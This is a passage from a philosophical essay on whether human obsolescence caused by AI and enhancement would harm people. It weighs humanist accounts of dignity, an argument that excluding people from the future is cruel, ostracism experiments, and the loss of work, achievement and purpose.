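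Organised humanism has more trouble with machines that might be conscious. The 2022 duty of care would seem to cover a sentient machine, though perhaps not if morality concerns only "living things". In Luxembourg, the members listed their responsibilities to future human generations, other animals and the ecosystem, and described AI as a tool to serve humanity. That is reasonable if AI systems have no interests. If some of them did, humanists would need more than a general assembly vote to justify letting human values alone define the ends, much as they would to justify letting only men's values define them.

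The essay's great strength is its attention to who decides. It objects that venture capitalists and chief executives are settling whether to create an intelligence that "could make us obsolete", with hardly any democratic oversight. The following year, the World Humanist Congress' *Ottawa Declaration* (2026) insisted that human progress is neither automatic nor inevitable, so people have to work for the future they want.

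### Humans as their own makers

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks humanists don't need to believe in a fixed human nature. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who said that a person, unlike a stone, has to decide what to be. He called this *autofabrication*, or self-making. Humans have always changed themselves with technologies such as cooking, writing and spectacles, so the fact that a technology alters people is no reason to object to it.

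Vallor values the freedom and practical wisdom to go on doing this, which is why she worries about AI. She compares today's systems to mirrors, because their makers train them on records of what people have said and done. A society that lets these systems make its choices may repeat its past, including its prejudices, while believing it is making progress. She thinks people could lose their humanity this way even if their genes stayed the same.

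*How to fall in love with humanity again* (Vox, 2026), Sigal Samuel's interview with Vallor, opens with a reader who told Samuel they were disgusted to be human. Samuel thinks this disgust drives some people towards transhumanism. Vallor describes the disgust as a symptom of a society in which people are tired, lonely and unable to trust one another, and she objects to those who present it as a more enlightened way of thinking. She admits that humanists were seriously mistaken to imagine that other living things had no feelings, intelligence or moral standing, but she doesn't think that correcting this mistake requires anyone to think less of humans.

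Her diagnosis is plausible, but it explains only why people might come to despise humanity, and they could be lonely and still be right. Bostrom and Ord's diagnosis of status quo bias has the same limitation. Both diagnoses are reasons to recheck an argument.

If human nature is no guide, people need another way to tell good technology from bad. One test in the spirit of this humanism is whether a technology widens the range of lives people can lead. A device that lets a paralysed woman speak passes this test. An implant that improves concentration might widen the options of the first few people who choose it, but if every employer came to demand one, nobody could keep a job without it. Cars had a similar effect. They let people go where they liked, but then made some towns almost impossible to live in without a car.

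The test is not enough on its own, because new ways to be miserable also widen the range. If humans have always remade themselves, it is also unclear why they should stop before becoming posthuman. Max More, after all, included self-transformation among his principles. I think the best available reply is that this humanism restricts who does the remaking and requires that people can later change course, but does not limit the result. It would then permit a slow, voluntary transformation that Fukuyama would want to prevent.

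### Reason or species

Most humanists want to say that every human being has dignity and that machines don't, but a basis for dignity that supports both claims is surprisingly hard to find. Test cases include a newborn girl, a man with advanced dementia, and a future machine that argues about right and wrong and keeps its agreements even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

If the basis is moral reason, as Kant thought, the machine may qualify, because he meant the moral law to bind all rational beings, not just human ones. It would be hard to establish whether the machine was acting on moral reasons or had only learned to talk as if it were. The girl can't yet reason about morality, though her potential to do so might count in her favour. The man has lost that ability and has no potential to regain it.

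If dignity is based on consciousness, the girl and the man both have it. So does a pig, which many humanists would find hard to accept if dignity is supposed to rule out slaughter. The machine has dignity if and only if it is conscious.

Basing dignity on species membership gives the answer humanists wanted, since it includes the girl and the man and excludes the machine. But it needs a separate defence. If you learned that a friend of twenty years had come from another planet and was not biologically human, you would surely not conclude that you could now sell her. So being human can't be *necessary* for dignity, though it might still be *sufficient*. Some philosophers, including Bernard Williams, have argued that loyalty to one's own species is not mere prejudice.

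A humanist could therefore hold that being human is enough for dignity, and so is being a rational or conscious person of any other kind. This view protects everyone humanists wanted to protect, but it requires them to admit that some machines might one day deserve the same protection.

If machines had dignity, humans would lose less than it may seem. Nobody could treat such a machine merely as a tool, and the people who built it might have to let it go, but humans would keep their own dignity. Dignity in Kant's sense has no degrees, so ten brilliant machines would not outweigh one ordinary woman, and she would have no duty to die for them. Humans could still lose their influence if engineers could make a billion copies of a machine and each copy had a vote. Equal dignity also gives no reason to prefer a future with humans to one inhabited only by machines with the same dignity, once everyone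 now alive has died a natural death.

Judith Shklar, Richard Rorty and Avishai Margalit avoid some of this difficulty by starting with cruelty and humiliation instead of asking what gives humans their worth.

### The four cases, and what transhumanists share

Humanists agree that functional obsolescence cannot make anyone worth less, but they disagree about whether it would be bad for people. The members of Humanists International hope for more leisure but also want governments to invest in training and better jobs. Catholic teaching puts more value on work itself, and John Paul II wrote in 1981 that people become in a sense more human through it. On that view, a fair share of the machines' earnings would not fully compensate for having nothing to do.

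Humanists of every kind oppose disempowerment more firmly than anything else. Kant objects to it even when the ruler is benevolent, and for Vallor it would mean that people had stopped making themselves. Fukuyama and Habermas would resist a world in which one group designed or ruled another.

Humanists disagree about human transformation. Fukuyama would restrict it. Habermas would stop parents from imposing it on children, except to prevent severe disease. A secular humanist could welcome it if it were safe, voluntary and open to all, and Vallor's view allows it as long as people remain free to reconsider.

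All of these views rule out replacement by force. Fukuyama's seems the most opposed in principle to peaceful replacement, because Factor X would disappear along with the species, but it is also the vaguest. The arguments from dignity and individual rights are stronger, but they give little reason to object to a last generation that chooses to have no children. A duty to future generations doesn't clearly give one either, since it may only require people to treat well whatever generations there are.

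Transhumanists agree with much of this. Bostrom and the secular humanists both trust reason and individual choice, care about all sentient beings, and want technology to benefit more than a small elite. Both also want to prevent catastrophe, although secular humanists write about the survival of humanity, while Bostrom writes about the survival of intelligent life from Earth.

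## When is it cruel to exclude people from the future?

Many people feel it would be cruel to build a future with no place for ordinary humans. This view has no accepted name, and no established school of philosophy defends it, so the argument here is reconstructed from the work of Judith Shklar, Richard Rorty and Avishai Margalit, who were writing about governments and societies rather than AI. They start from what people do to one another, so they can condemn the mistreatment of a newborn or a man with dementia without first deciding whether dignity comes from the ability to reason or from being human. *Exclusion* means being shut out of the goods, decisions or recognition that others in a society share.

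### Cruelty, solidarity and humiliation

The political theorist Shklar (1982), in *Putting Cruelty First*, defines cruelty as "the wilful inflicting of physical pain on a weaker being" to cause anguish and fear. Putting cruelty first means ranking it as the worst vice, one that no higher purpose, such as the honour of God or the needs of the state, can excuse. Her main example is the Spanish conquest of the Americas, in which soldiers slaughtered people for gold while talking of converting them.

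She later widened the definition a little. Her 1989 version, which Invernizzi (2026) quotes in *Putting Public Cruelty First*, covers emotional as well as physical pain, though only "secondarily", and still requires that the stronger party inflict the pain deliberately.

For someone who considers cruelty the worst vice, inequality matters mainly because it makes cruelty easier. Even Machiavelli knew that a ruler can be cruel to inferiors but not to equals. In *Ordinary Vices* (1984), Shklar adds that no amount of benevolence is enough to protect an unarmed population from its rulers. Anyone who agrees with her would not want to depend on the kindness of much more capable machines, however kind they had been so far.

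*Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* (Douglass, 2023) notes that Rorty, an American philosopher, adopted Shklar's understanding of liberalism. In *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989), Rorty described liberals as people who think cruelty is the worst thing we do. He didn't believe that all humans share some essence that explains why cruelty is wrong. In his view, people create solidarity by widening the group they call "us". They come to see differences of tribe, religion or race as unimportant compared with their shared capacity to suffer pain and humiliation. He thought novels and journalism did more to bring this about than philosophy.

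Rorty also gave humiliation a bigger role than Shklar did. He thought the best way to cause people lasting pain was to humiliate them by making whatever mattered most to them look futile, obsolete and powerless. One of his examples is a child whose treasured possessions an adult sees as rubbish to throw away.

In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Margalit argued that a decent society is one whose institutions do not humiliate people. He defines humiliation as any behaviour or condition that gives someone a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. Lukes, in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (1997), quotes Margalit's three elements of humiliation: treating human beings as if they were beasts, machines or subhumans; acting in ways that show or lead to their loss of basic control; and rejecting them from the "Family of Man". Margalit requires a *sound*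 reason because feelings can mislead. Touchy people may feel humiliated when nobody has humiliated them, and proud people may refuse to feel a real humiliation.

### The argument in steps

Together these ideas give an argument against making humans obsolete:

1. Cruelty is the worst thing people do to one another, and benefits to others do not excuse it.
2. Humiliating people is a form of cruelty.
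3. A society humiliates people when it shuts them out of the goods, decisions and recognition that its other members share.
4. A future in which machines or enhanced people had made ordinary humans obsolete would shut them out in this way.
5. So it would be cruel to bring about such a future, and no benefit to anyone else would excuse it.

All four premises are open to doubt. If cruelty always outweighed everything else, it would be wrong to embarrass one person even to cure a disease that kills millions, so the argument should probably cover only grave cruelty. Gómez Ramos (2018), in *La insuficiencia política del 'rechazo de la crueldad'*, doubts that rejecting cruelty is enough to base a political theory on, even when combined with a sense of injustice. The claim about exclusion is also too broad, because a chess club can turn away a weak player without humiliating her. It is more plausible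 when people are excluded from something every member of a society has a claim to, such as a vote or a fair hearing. Whether obsolescence would exclude people depends on what kind it was. Citizens who lived on a share of the income from robots and still elected the government might not be excluded from much.

But the weakest premise is that humiliation is a form of cruelty. Shklar means deliberate cruelty, whereas Margalit thinks people can be humiliated without anyone intending it. Lukes quotes him as saying that "we can ignore the subjective intentions of the humiliators" when they are clerks, police officers or other agents of an institution. The argument uses Margalit's broader concept to count unintended exclusion as humiliation, then treats it as seriously as Shklar treats deliberate cruelty. It is not obvious that this is justified.

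### A market that stops needing people

Imagine a port town where most adults load ships or work in the offices nearby. Over ten years the shipping companies buy machines that do all of this work more cheaply, until nobody needs anything the townspeople can do. Each company buys them because its rivals have, and customers choose whoever charges least. Nobody wishes the townspeople any harm, and most of the customers have never heard of the town.

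By Shklar's definition, nobody has been cruel to the people in the port town, because nobody set out to cause them pain. Invernizzi suggests that cruelty becomes *public* when there is a lasting inequality between strong and weak, laws or institutions are involved, the suffering is arbitrary or unnecessary, and fear is widespread. The town has the inequality and probably the fear. It would also meet the other two conditions if, for example, the government stopped the benefits of anyone who protested.

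Margalit's account covers more cases, because he thinks conditions can humiliate people as well as actions can. He requires that human beings brought the conditions about, by doing something or by failing to, so the frailty of old age does not count. A market meets this requirement, since it consists of human decisions. However, losing a job to a better machine does not in itself make a docker subhuman or cast him out of the human family, though what happens to him afterwards might. He loses control over basic parts of his life if he has to queue for food and explain to an official how he spent every pound, but not if he receives the same money as a right. Being replaced by the same machines could therefore be humiliating for dockers in one country but not in another, depending on how each country supports them.

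Shklar's concept of *passive injustice* fits the town better. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), she described it as the failure of citizens to respond to wrongs they could do something about. Invernizzi retells her example of a cashier who gives a shopper the wrong change and ignores her protests. A woman waiting in line sees this and says nothing, which Shklar considers passively unjust. Voters who watched the port town decline and refused to pay for any help would be in a similar position.

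Douglass argues that readers should keep Shklar's account of injustice separate from her account of cruelty, and that people who come to regard injustice as the greater evil may make cruelty easier. Calling the voters passively unjust is therefore a weaker charge than calling them cruel, though it is easier to prove. Shklar also limited the charge of passive injustice to citizens of constitutional democracies, so it wouldn't clearly apply to an AI company whose products emptied a port on another continent. Invernizzi would cautiously extend it across borders to people who have good information about avoidable suffering and could respond but choose not to.

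The stronger charge still has some merit. Most people would call a landlord cruel if he left the heating off all January to save money, even if he took no pleasure in his tenants' shivering. He knew what he was doing to them and could easily have stopped. If cruelty includes this kind of callousness, a narrower version of the premise is still true: excluding people is cruel when those responsible know what it does to them, could reasonably prevent it, and carry on anyway. Thousands of scattered customers rarely meet these conditions, but a government or a very large company could.

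### What exclusion does to people

Psychologists call being ignored and excluded *ostracism*, and they usually study its effects with a computer game called Cyberball. A participant believes she is tossing a virtual ball with two other people, but the program controls both of the other players. In one version, they throw her the ball as often as they throw it to each other. In the other, she catches it twice at the start and never again. Afterwards she typically answers questions about her mood and four basic needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and the feeling that her existence is meaningful.

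In *How Low Can You Go?* (2004), Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson tested whether it mattered who did the excluding. They told some participants that the other two players were people, and told others that a computer controlled those players. Exclusion made participants in both groups feel that all four needs were less well met, by about the same amount. In a second experiment, they told some participants that the other players were only following a script, so nobody had chosen to leave them out. Exclusion still hurt these participants.

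*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, that includes both experiments. In the first, which had 62 participants, the estimated effect of exclusion was 1.63 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). Thinking that the other players were computers changed this by only 0.11, far too little to distinguish from chance in such a small group. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

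Money doesn't seem to stop exclusion from hurting either, at least in small amounts. In 2006, Ilja van Beest and Kipling Williams reported experiments in which some participants lost money every time they caught the ball, so being left out saved them money. They still felt worse when the others excluded them.

The meta-analysis covered 120 studies with 11,869 participants. On the first measure taken after the game, excluded players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player scored worse than about 91 percent of included players. By the last measure, taken an average of about five minutes after the game, the gap had shrunk to roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between studies, and exclusion affected how people felt about themselves more than how they treated others.

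This is strong evidence that exclusion hurts immediately and can hurt even without malice, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of lifelong exclusion. Only two of the 120 games lasted more than five minutes, the average participant was about 20, and only 3 percent of the studies came from Asian countries. Some studies found that people recovered completely within ten minutes, while in another, people with high social anxiety had not fully recovered after 45 minutes. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* describes participants who reported a more negative impact several hours after leaving the laboratory, even though the researchers had already explained the deception. Williams expects months or years of ostracism to lead to helplessness, alienation and depression, but researchers could not ethically test this in a laboratory.

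A person excluded in Cyberball also watches everyone else keep playing. If machines left a whole generation behind, its members would still have one another, which might make the exclusion hurt considerably less.

The experiments complicate Margalit's position. People who believe that a computer program left them out still feel rejected by humanity, though they have no sound reason to. *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* argues that philosophers have explained humiliation too abstractly, in terms of human dignity, and proposes an account closer to actual psychology. On that account, being left out of Cyberball may be mildly humiliating. But the more humiliation depends only on how someone feels, the less it shows that anyone has done wrong. The experiments support the claim that obsolete people would suffer from exclusion, but leave open whether anyone would be treating them cruelly.

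### An unenhanced minority

Other humans might also leave some people behind. Suppose most people eventually have an implant that improves memory and speeds up thinking. Nobody bans people without one, but they find it harder to get work or follow public debates.

A simple model shows how people could end up under pressure to have the implant even if they would rather nobody had it. Suppose it is worth 2 units of well-being to its owner in itself, but costs 5 in money, surgery and changes she would prefer to avoid. Suppose also that people without it lose out as it spreads, so that when a share n of the population has it, each of them loses 10n. Then

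- a person with the implant ends up at 2 − 5 = −3;
- a person without it ends up at −10n.

While few people have implants, refusing is better. Once more than 30 percent have them, a refuser loses more than 3 and does better to give in. If a few enthusiasts who don't mind the loss push the share past that point, everybody else follows and ends up at −3, when they would have stayed at 0 if nobody had started. Each choice is sensible and nobody forces anyone, but the people who held out longest would have good reason to feel coerced.

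The numbers are invented, and if the implant were worth 8 in itself, everyone would gain from having one. Literacy put similar pressure on people who could not read, and hardly anyone regrets that it spread. So pressure to enhance isn't always harmful, but it can be real. When the journal *Nature* polled 1,400 readers in 2008, about a third said they would feel pressure to give their children drugs that improve concentration or memory if other children at school were taking them. Readers chose whether to answer, so the figure is only a rough guide.

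The holdouts would lose their place in what the philosopher Allen Buchanan, in a 1996 essay, called the *dominant cooperative scheme*, the main set of institutions and practices through which people in a society work together. Whether someone can take part depends on the scheme as well as on their abilities. If a family picks bridge for its card game, the five-year-old can't play, though there is nothing wrong with her. But the adults also have a legitimate interest in a game that doesn't bore them. An enhanced majority would likewise have a legitimate interest in faster and more complicated institutions, so it wouldn't have to give them all up to accommodate everyone else. But it could reasonably be asked to keep some slower ways of voting, learning and going to court.

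Many people fear something worse, that enhanced people would count for more morally. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), Buchanan doubted that enhancement could create beings with a higher moral status than ordinary persons. On a common view, people have equal status because they can all act for reasons and hold one another responsible. Abilities above that threshold make no difference, so a brilliant physicist has no higher status than her neighbour. A higher status would seem to require a new capacity that differs from reason as much as reason differs from merely feeling pain, and nobody has said what that capacity would be. Agar replied in 2013 that our failure to describe it is no reassurance, since a creature without reason could not have described reason either. He thinks a higher status is possible and that it would be wrong to create beings with it, because they might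 be entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for their own ends.

The threshold view seems more plausible, but it gives people limited protection because equal moral status doesn't guarantee equal rights. A ten-year-old matters as much as her mother but cannot sign a contract or vote. As Buchanan saw, an enhanced majority might come to regard ordinary adults in the same way, as people who matter and need looking after. Even if everyone treated them kindly, these adults would have lost control over basic parts of their lives, which Margalit counts as a mark of humiliation.

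Lukes offers a way to tell unfair exclusion from the ordinary kind. He thinks Margalit's examples of humiliation are too varied to share a single explanation, and concentrates on *ascriptive humiliation*, in which the powerful mistreat people for what they are rather than for anything they do. A hospital that refuses to consider surgeons without implants, however good their records, humiliates them in this sense. If it instead tests all its surgeons and finds that one without an implant is too slow for one kind of operation, it does not obviously humiliate her. Lukes notes that apparently unbiased tests can still have discriminatory effects. An exam that gives everyone ten minutes would be an example if the job itself allowed an hour.

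### Wide access and the dragon

Transhumanists can reply with Bostrom's condition of wide access. If anyone who wants an implant can have one, nobody is excluded for lack of money. This is a good answer for the poor, but it doesn't help people who refuse implants, whether from religious belief or because they share Agar's fear of losing what they value. A transhumanist can say that these people chose their own exclusion, which seems fair if they miss only the benefit of the implant itself. But if refusing also means losing their livelihood and their say in government, they didn't have much of a choice. Wide access would need to include a tolerable life for those who decline.

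Transhumanists can also charge their critics with cruelty. In Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), a dragon demands ten thousand people to eat every day. Nobody can defeat it, so people adapt. Priests promise the victims an afterlife, the king's officials build railways to deliver them efficiently, and a learned adviser explains that being eaten is part of human nature. At a public meeting, a small boy shouts that the dragon is bad because it ate his grandmother. The king finally agrees to build a weapon, which takes years. On the night it is ready, a young man begs him to stop the last train because his father is on it, but the king refuses because that might alert the dragon. The weapon works, and the king weeps for the people he could have saved by starting earlier.

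The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that people have become so used to death from old age that they make up justifications for it, and that they have an urgent duty to look for a cure. If it is cruel to allow suffering that you know about and could prevent, then it may be cruel to obstruct research that would save people. Those who object to enhancement can't use a broad definition of cruelty for the port town and a narrower one for medicine.

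The fable is persuasive about ageing, but readers can easily draw too much from it. The townspeople spend money and a few anxious years killing the dragon, and afterwards everyone is better off. Some technologies may be like this. A drug that kept people healthy at 110 would shut nobody out if everyone could afford it. But someone can want that drug without wanting to triple human intelligence, let alone wanting machines to replace humanity. The duty to fight disease is a reason to develop treatments, but it is a reason for more radical changes only if the treatments depend on them.

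### Digital minds on the outside

Successionists can make a similar reply on behalf of artificial minds. Rorty asked people to keep widening the group whose pain counts. If some digital minds could suffer, it would be hard to justify including only humans, and a society that created such minds and then used, copied and deleted them as it pleased might be the cruellest of all. The conquerors Shklar describes found it easy to say that God could not have put souls into the bodies of people who looked and lived differently. She quotes Montesquieu's bitter joke that Christians could not allow their victims to be men, because then people might suspect that "we were not Christian". Companies that profited from digital minds would have a similar motive to deny that those minds could feel.

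This is a serious argument for treating digital minds with care if they can suffer, but a weaker one for succession. Declining to create a mind isn't cruel to it, because cruelty requires a victim and a mind that nobody has built doesn't exist. Including newcomers also doesn't require existing members to leave. And since Rorty's solidarity rests on shared pain and humiliation, much depends on whether a machine can feel them. A program that learned to write from human texts could describe suffering movingly without feeling any. If people gave up their own place for such programs, they would suffer exclusion without relieving anyone's suffering.

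Hatred of cruelty can also lead people towards succession. In Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, the philosopher Ian James Kidd argues that much of transhumanism comes from a harsh moral judgment of humanity. On this view, humans are greedy, violent and biased, no reform will change this, and the morally best world would therefore have no humans in it. This may describe some successionists, but it doesn't describe Bostrom very well, because he writes much more about the good things humans are missing than about how badly they behave.

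Shklar warned decades ago that misanthropy is "one of the hazards of putting cruelty first". Montaigne, the sixteenth-century essayist she admired most, hated cruelty so much that at times he could find nothing good to say about human beings and praised animals instead, though he never suggested that people should stop having children. Shklar thought hating humanity was a poor cure for its vices. She also noticed that people who despise humanity tend to credit its victims with virtues the victims don't have. Someone who expects artificial minds to be gentler than humans may be making the same mistake, since nobody yet knows how such minds would treat anyone weaker than themselves.

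### A species that dwindles

The charge of cruelty is strongest when some people can see others being pushed aside and have the power to intervene. It explains why a government could wrong its citizens while keeping them fed and entertained, and why a splendid future for most people would not make up for humiliating the rest. But the charge applies only if there is someone to humiliate. Shklar, as quoted by Invernizzi, was concerned with "victimizers and victims here and now".

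Suppose the last human generation freely decides to have no children. Machines look after its members well, consult them about everything, and treat them with respect, and they die old and without pain. Nobody has excluded them from anything, so nobody has been cruel, even on a much wider definition of cruelty. Anyone who still thinks the end of humanity would be a terrible loss needs a reason other than cruelty.

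However, it would matter a good deal why the children were never born. Couples might decide against having them because they had heard all their lives that people were no longer useful. The decline would be unforced and would look just as peaceful from outside, but it would have started because people had been humiliated.

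## Is it a harm to live on after machines do everything better?

Suppose machines do every kind of work better than people can, but nobody humiliates anyone, everyone receives a comfortable share of the proceeds, and people live at least as long as they do now. This is the mildest form of functional obsolescence. Some philosophers think people would still lose something important, while others think most people would be better off than they are today.

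### What work gives a baker

Suppose a woman bakes the bread for her village until a company installs a machine that bakes better bread for almost nothing. Her work had benefited her in at least five ways. She earned an income, used skills such as judging dough by touch, and achieved things such as getting croissants right after a winter of failures. She also contributed to the lives of her neighbours, who ate what she baked and gave her recognition for it.

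| Good | Does she have to be the best? | Do others have to need her work? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No | Only if people have no other way to get one |
| Skill | No | No, though she may get less practice |
| Achievement | Only for titles and records | No |
| Contribution | Only if the best can serve everyone | Yes |
| Recognition | For fame, often; for friendship, no | Partly |

People have rarely had to be the best at their work to be needed. Nearly every baker, surgeon and singer has known of a better one, but people still needed them because the best baker in a country can't bake for everyone. A company can copy a machine as often as it likes, so a machine that does the work better leaves no such gap for others to fill.

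Contribution is therefore the good most at risk. One way to measure the baker's contribution is by the difference she makes:

contribution = V(she bakes) − V(she does not),

where V is how well the village fares. If the machine takes over whenever she stops, her contribution is zero, or less than zero if its bread is better.

This measure is probably too strict. If two lifeguards see a child drowning and the nearer one pulls him out, she has saved his life, even though her colleague would have done it a few seconds later. But if the colleague is a machine that never fails and the lifeguard insists on going in first, she is risking the child's life so that she can be the one who saves it.

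People also need one another in ways that have little to do with how well they do things. A boy who wants his grandfather at his birthday party wants him in particular, however good a substitute might be. Better machines wouldn't change this, so a person could still matter to someone even if their work had no value to anyone.

### Anders and the shame of being born

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who fled the Nazis, thought that machines could damage people's self-respect without anyone intending it. His main book appeared in German in 1956, but its first volume came out in English, as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, only in 2025. Toscano's *The Promethean Gap* recounts the book's opening, in which a friend takes a guided tour of a Californian factory during Anders's wartime exile. Anders noticed that his friend hid his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to show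 in front of the machines.

Anders called this feeling *Promethean shame*, after the Titan who gave humans fire. Grigenti's *Günther Anders* describes it as the shame people feel at the high quality of things they have made. Anders thought his friend was ashamed of having been born rather than made. Engineers choose each part of a machine for a purpose, whereas nobody designed the human hand. Anders also believed that people had begun to envy the way a factory can replace a broken product with an identical one. Someone who feels Promethean shame sees having no equivalent as a defect, whereas Kant thought it gave a person dignity.

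Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) quotes Anders's explanation of why people aren't simply proud of the machines human beings have built. Most people have no part in making the products around them and encounter them in shops, as things they can or can't afford. They therefore see the products as "proof of one's own insufficiency", while an inventor might see them as proof of human power.

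The shame is part of what Anders called the *Promethean gap*, the growing distance between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. His main example was the hydrogen bomb. People could build it, but they couldn't properly imagine what it would do or mourn the hundreds of thousands it might kill.

Anders said openly that he exaggerated, because he thought some things could not be seen otherwise. He did not try to measure how many people felt as his friend did. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, adds that Anders blamed mechanisation for the shame and neglected capitalism. This criticism is fair, since a docker who owns a share of a crane may feel differently about it from one who does not.

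The shame also rests on a mistake. Weightlifters aren't embarrassed by forklifts, because they never thought the point of weightlifting was to move pallets. Someone feels Promethean shame only if she judges herself by a standard that suits machines. If many people did this, their suffering would be real despite the mistake, but they could remedy it by giving up that standard without giving up the machines.

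### The achievement gap

Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 world titles at the board game Go, lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) begin *Automation, work and the achievement gap* with his retirement and argue that many ordinary workers may lose something similar.

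They name four things that make an achievement greater: how valuable the result is, how much the person, rather than luck, produced it, how much effort or sacrifice it took, and how freely the person committed to it. A lottery winner has not achieved her wealth, because luck produced it. No single factor is decisive, however. Someone forced to run a marathon at gunpoint has still done something impressive, even though she didn't commit to it freely.

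When a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses the achievements that came with it. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs but work alongside machines. In a car factory, some might repair the robots. They keep production going, but the cars are no longer really their work, just as a road crew helps stage a concert but doesn't perform it. Others might build whatever an algorithm had designed, as warehouse workers already follow routes planned by software. This takes plenty of effort but little of their own thought.

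Engineers who design a car and leave robots to build it keep the strongest claim to achievement. Even they may lose some of that claim if the machine finds its own solutions. AlphaGo's programmers, for example, did not think of its winning moves. John Danaher and Sven Nyholm conclude that automation tends to weaken every source of achievement except free commitment, and they call this loss an *achievement gap*.

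*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to them, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but finds the idea of a gap ambiguous. Automation can remove one achievement while making another possible. For instance, an architect who no longer has to do structural calculations might design a more ambitious building. So a gap in one part of a job does not mean that people achieve less overall. But if machines did everything better, they would also design better buildings than the architect.

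Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses. Employers could give workers more independence and companionship, leave room for a human touch such as hand carving on factory furniture, or encourage people to take pride in what the whole team produces. People could also look for achievement outside work. The first three seem rather weak, as Danaher and Nyholm partly admit, because good morale is little comfort to someone whose job is stapling paper.

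Activities outside work are a much more promising place to look for achievements that machines can't make pointless. People kept climbing Everest after a French pilot landed a helicopter on the summit in 2005. An achievement of this kind depends on what the climber does, so it remains an achievement even when there is an easier way to the top. The main point of a medical discovery, by contrast, is to help patients, so a researcher who turned down a machine's cure in order to find her own would deserve blame.

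### Danaher's case for leaving work behind

John Danaher, an Irish law lecturer, is more hopeful than the paper on achievement may suggest. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he writes that "human obsolescence is imminent" and calls this an opportunity for optimism. He told an interviewer, Mason, in *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?* that he meant what people do would become less significant, not that they would die out. He defines obsolescence in the book as being "no longer useful or used", but he also uses the word for disempowerment, the loss of human control over the fate of the planet.

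Danaher argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hurry to get rid of it. He thinks people should hate their jobs even if they enjoy them now. His reasons include income inequality and the insecurity of platform work, in which people take jobs one at a time through an app.

This is a strong case for freeing the warehouse worker, provided he still has an income, but a weaker one for freeing the village baker. If most jobs are bad, that is a reason to abolish the bad ones, but it gives her no reason to be glad about losing hers. She might accept the loss because it makes the world better for others. Under the comparative definition of harm, though, she would still have been harmed unless her new life went at least as well as the one she lost.

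Danaher is much less optimistic about automating the rest of life. He thinks it could block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, expose them to manipulation, and turn them into passive recipients of benefits. He sees some merit in merging with machines to try to keep up, but doubts that it is practical. He prefers what he calls a *virtual utopia*, in which people leave the running of the world to machines and live largely in worlds that machines sustain.

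Danaher counts a good deal of ordinary life as virtual already, so a virtual utopia need not involve a headset. Games are his most convincing example. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits thought that people who had everything they needed would have nothing left to do but play games.

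Games would preserve skill and achievement, and players would still admire one another. But games would preserve hardly any contribution, because nobody needs their results. Whether Danaher's utopia would be good enough therefore depends on how much contribution matters for its own sake.

### Bostrom on purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "solved world", in which technology has reached its limits and humanity has used it well. He distinguishes *shallow redundancy*, in which nobody needs people's labour, from *deep redundancy*, in which most of what people do with their free time also loses its practical point. A retired man who runs for his health would need another reason to run if a pill made him just as healthy. Gardening, shopping and much of bringing up children could also lose their practical point.

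Bostrom defends life in such a world on five grounds. People could feel enormous pleasure. Their experiences could have rich content, such as an understanding of beauty or truth. They could do activities for their own sake. They could have *artificial purposes*, goals they adopt to have something to strive for. They could also remain involved in traditions and relationships that require their own participation. For example, a daughter could lay flowers on a parent's grave even if a machine would do it more neatly, because the tradition calls for her to do it herself.

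Artificial purposes may seem too easy to give up. Someone who decides to swim across a lake can change her mind at any time, but a doctor in an epidemic has patients who need treatment whatever she decides. Purposes that come from other people are harder to give up. If a friend wants you in particular to sing at his wedding, and would not accept a better singer, you have a real reason to practise. A solved world would have no epidemics to fight, but it could contain many purposes like this.

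A doctor might miss fighting malaria epidemics once the disease is gone, but it would be monstrous for her to bring it back so that people needed her again. This shows that sparing people the disease matters more than the purpose she got from treating it, though not that the purpose was worthless. She can be glad that malaria is gone and still have lost something, as parents do when their children grow up.

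So permanent comfort could involve a loss and still be better on balance. How much people lost would vary. Someone who had worked only for the money would lose very little, while someone who had devoted their life to fighting disease might never find anything to replace that work.

### Yesterday's child

Other human beings could also make people obsolete. In *Yesterday's Child* (2019), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what would happen if parents could edit the genes of embryos and the technology improved quickly. Children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030, but worse genes than those conceived in 2040. Doctors could not give older children the newer edits, because effective editing has to happen in the embryo. Sparrow had already called the resulting competition an "enhanced rat race" in *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015).

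Suppose that each year's edits add one point of ability, and that the workforce has equal numbers of people of every age from 20 to 60. A woman who starts work at 20 is among the most able workers. By 40, half of her colleagues are more able than she is, and by 60 nearly all of them are, although her own abilities haven't changed. Every generation gets the same amount of time near the top, but nearly everyone falls in rank throughout their working life. Sparrow cites evidence that being below others upsets people more than being above them pleases them. If so, the early years would not make up for the later ones.

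Older workers already find that employers prefer people with newer skills. Sparrow gives three reasons why obsolete genes would be worse. A programmer can retrain, but she can't replace the genes in every cell of her body. Obsolete genes would also affect more of her life than outdated skills do. Finally, people tend to regard their genes as more fundamental to who they are than their skills. Parents who chose their child's genes might be disappointed, because the values behind that choice would also imply that children enhanced later were better.

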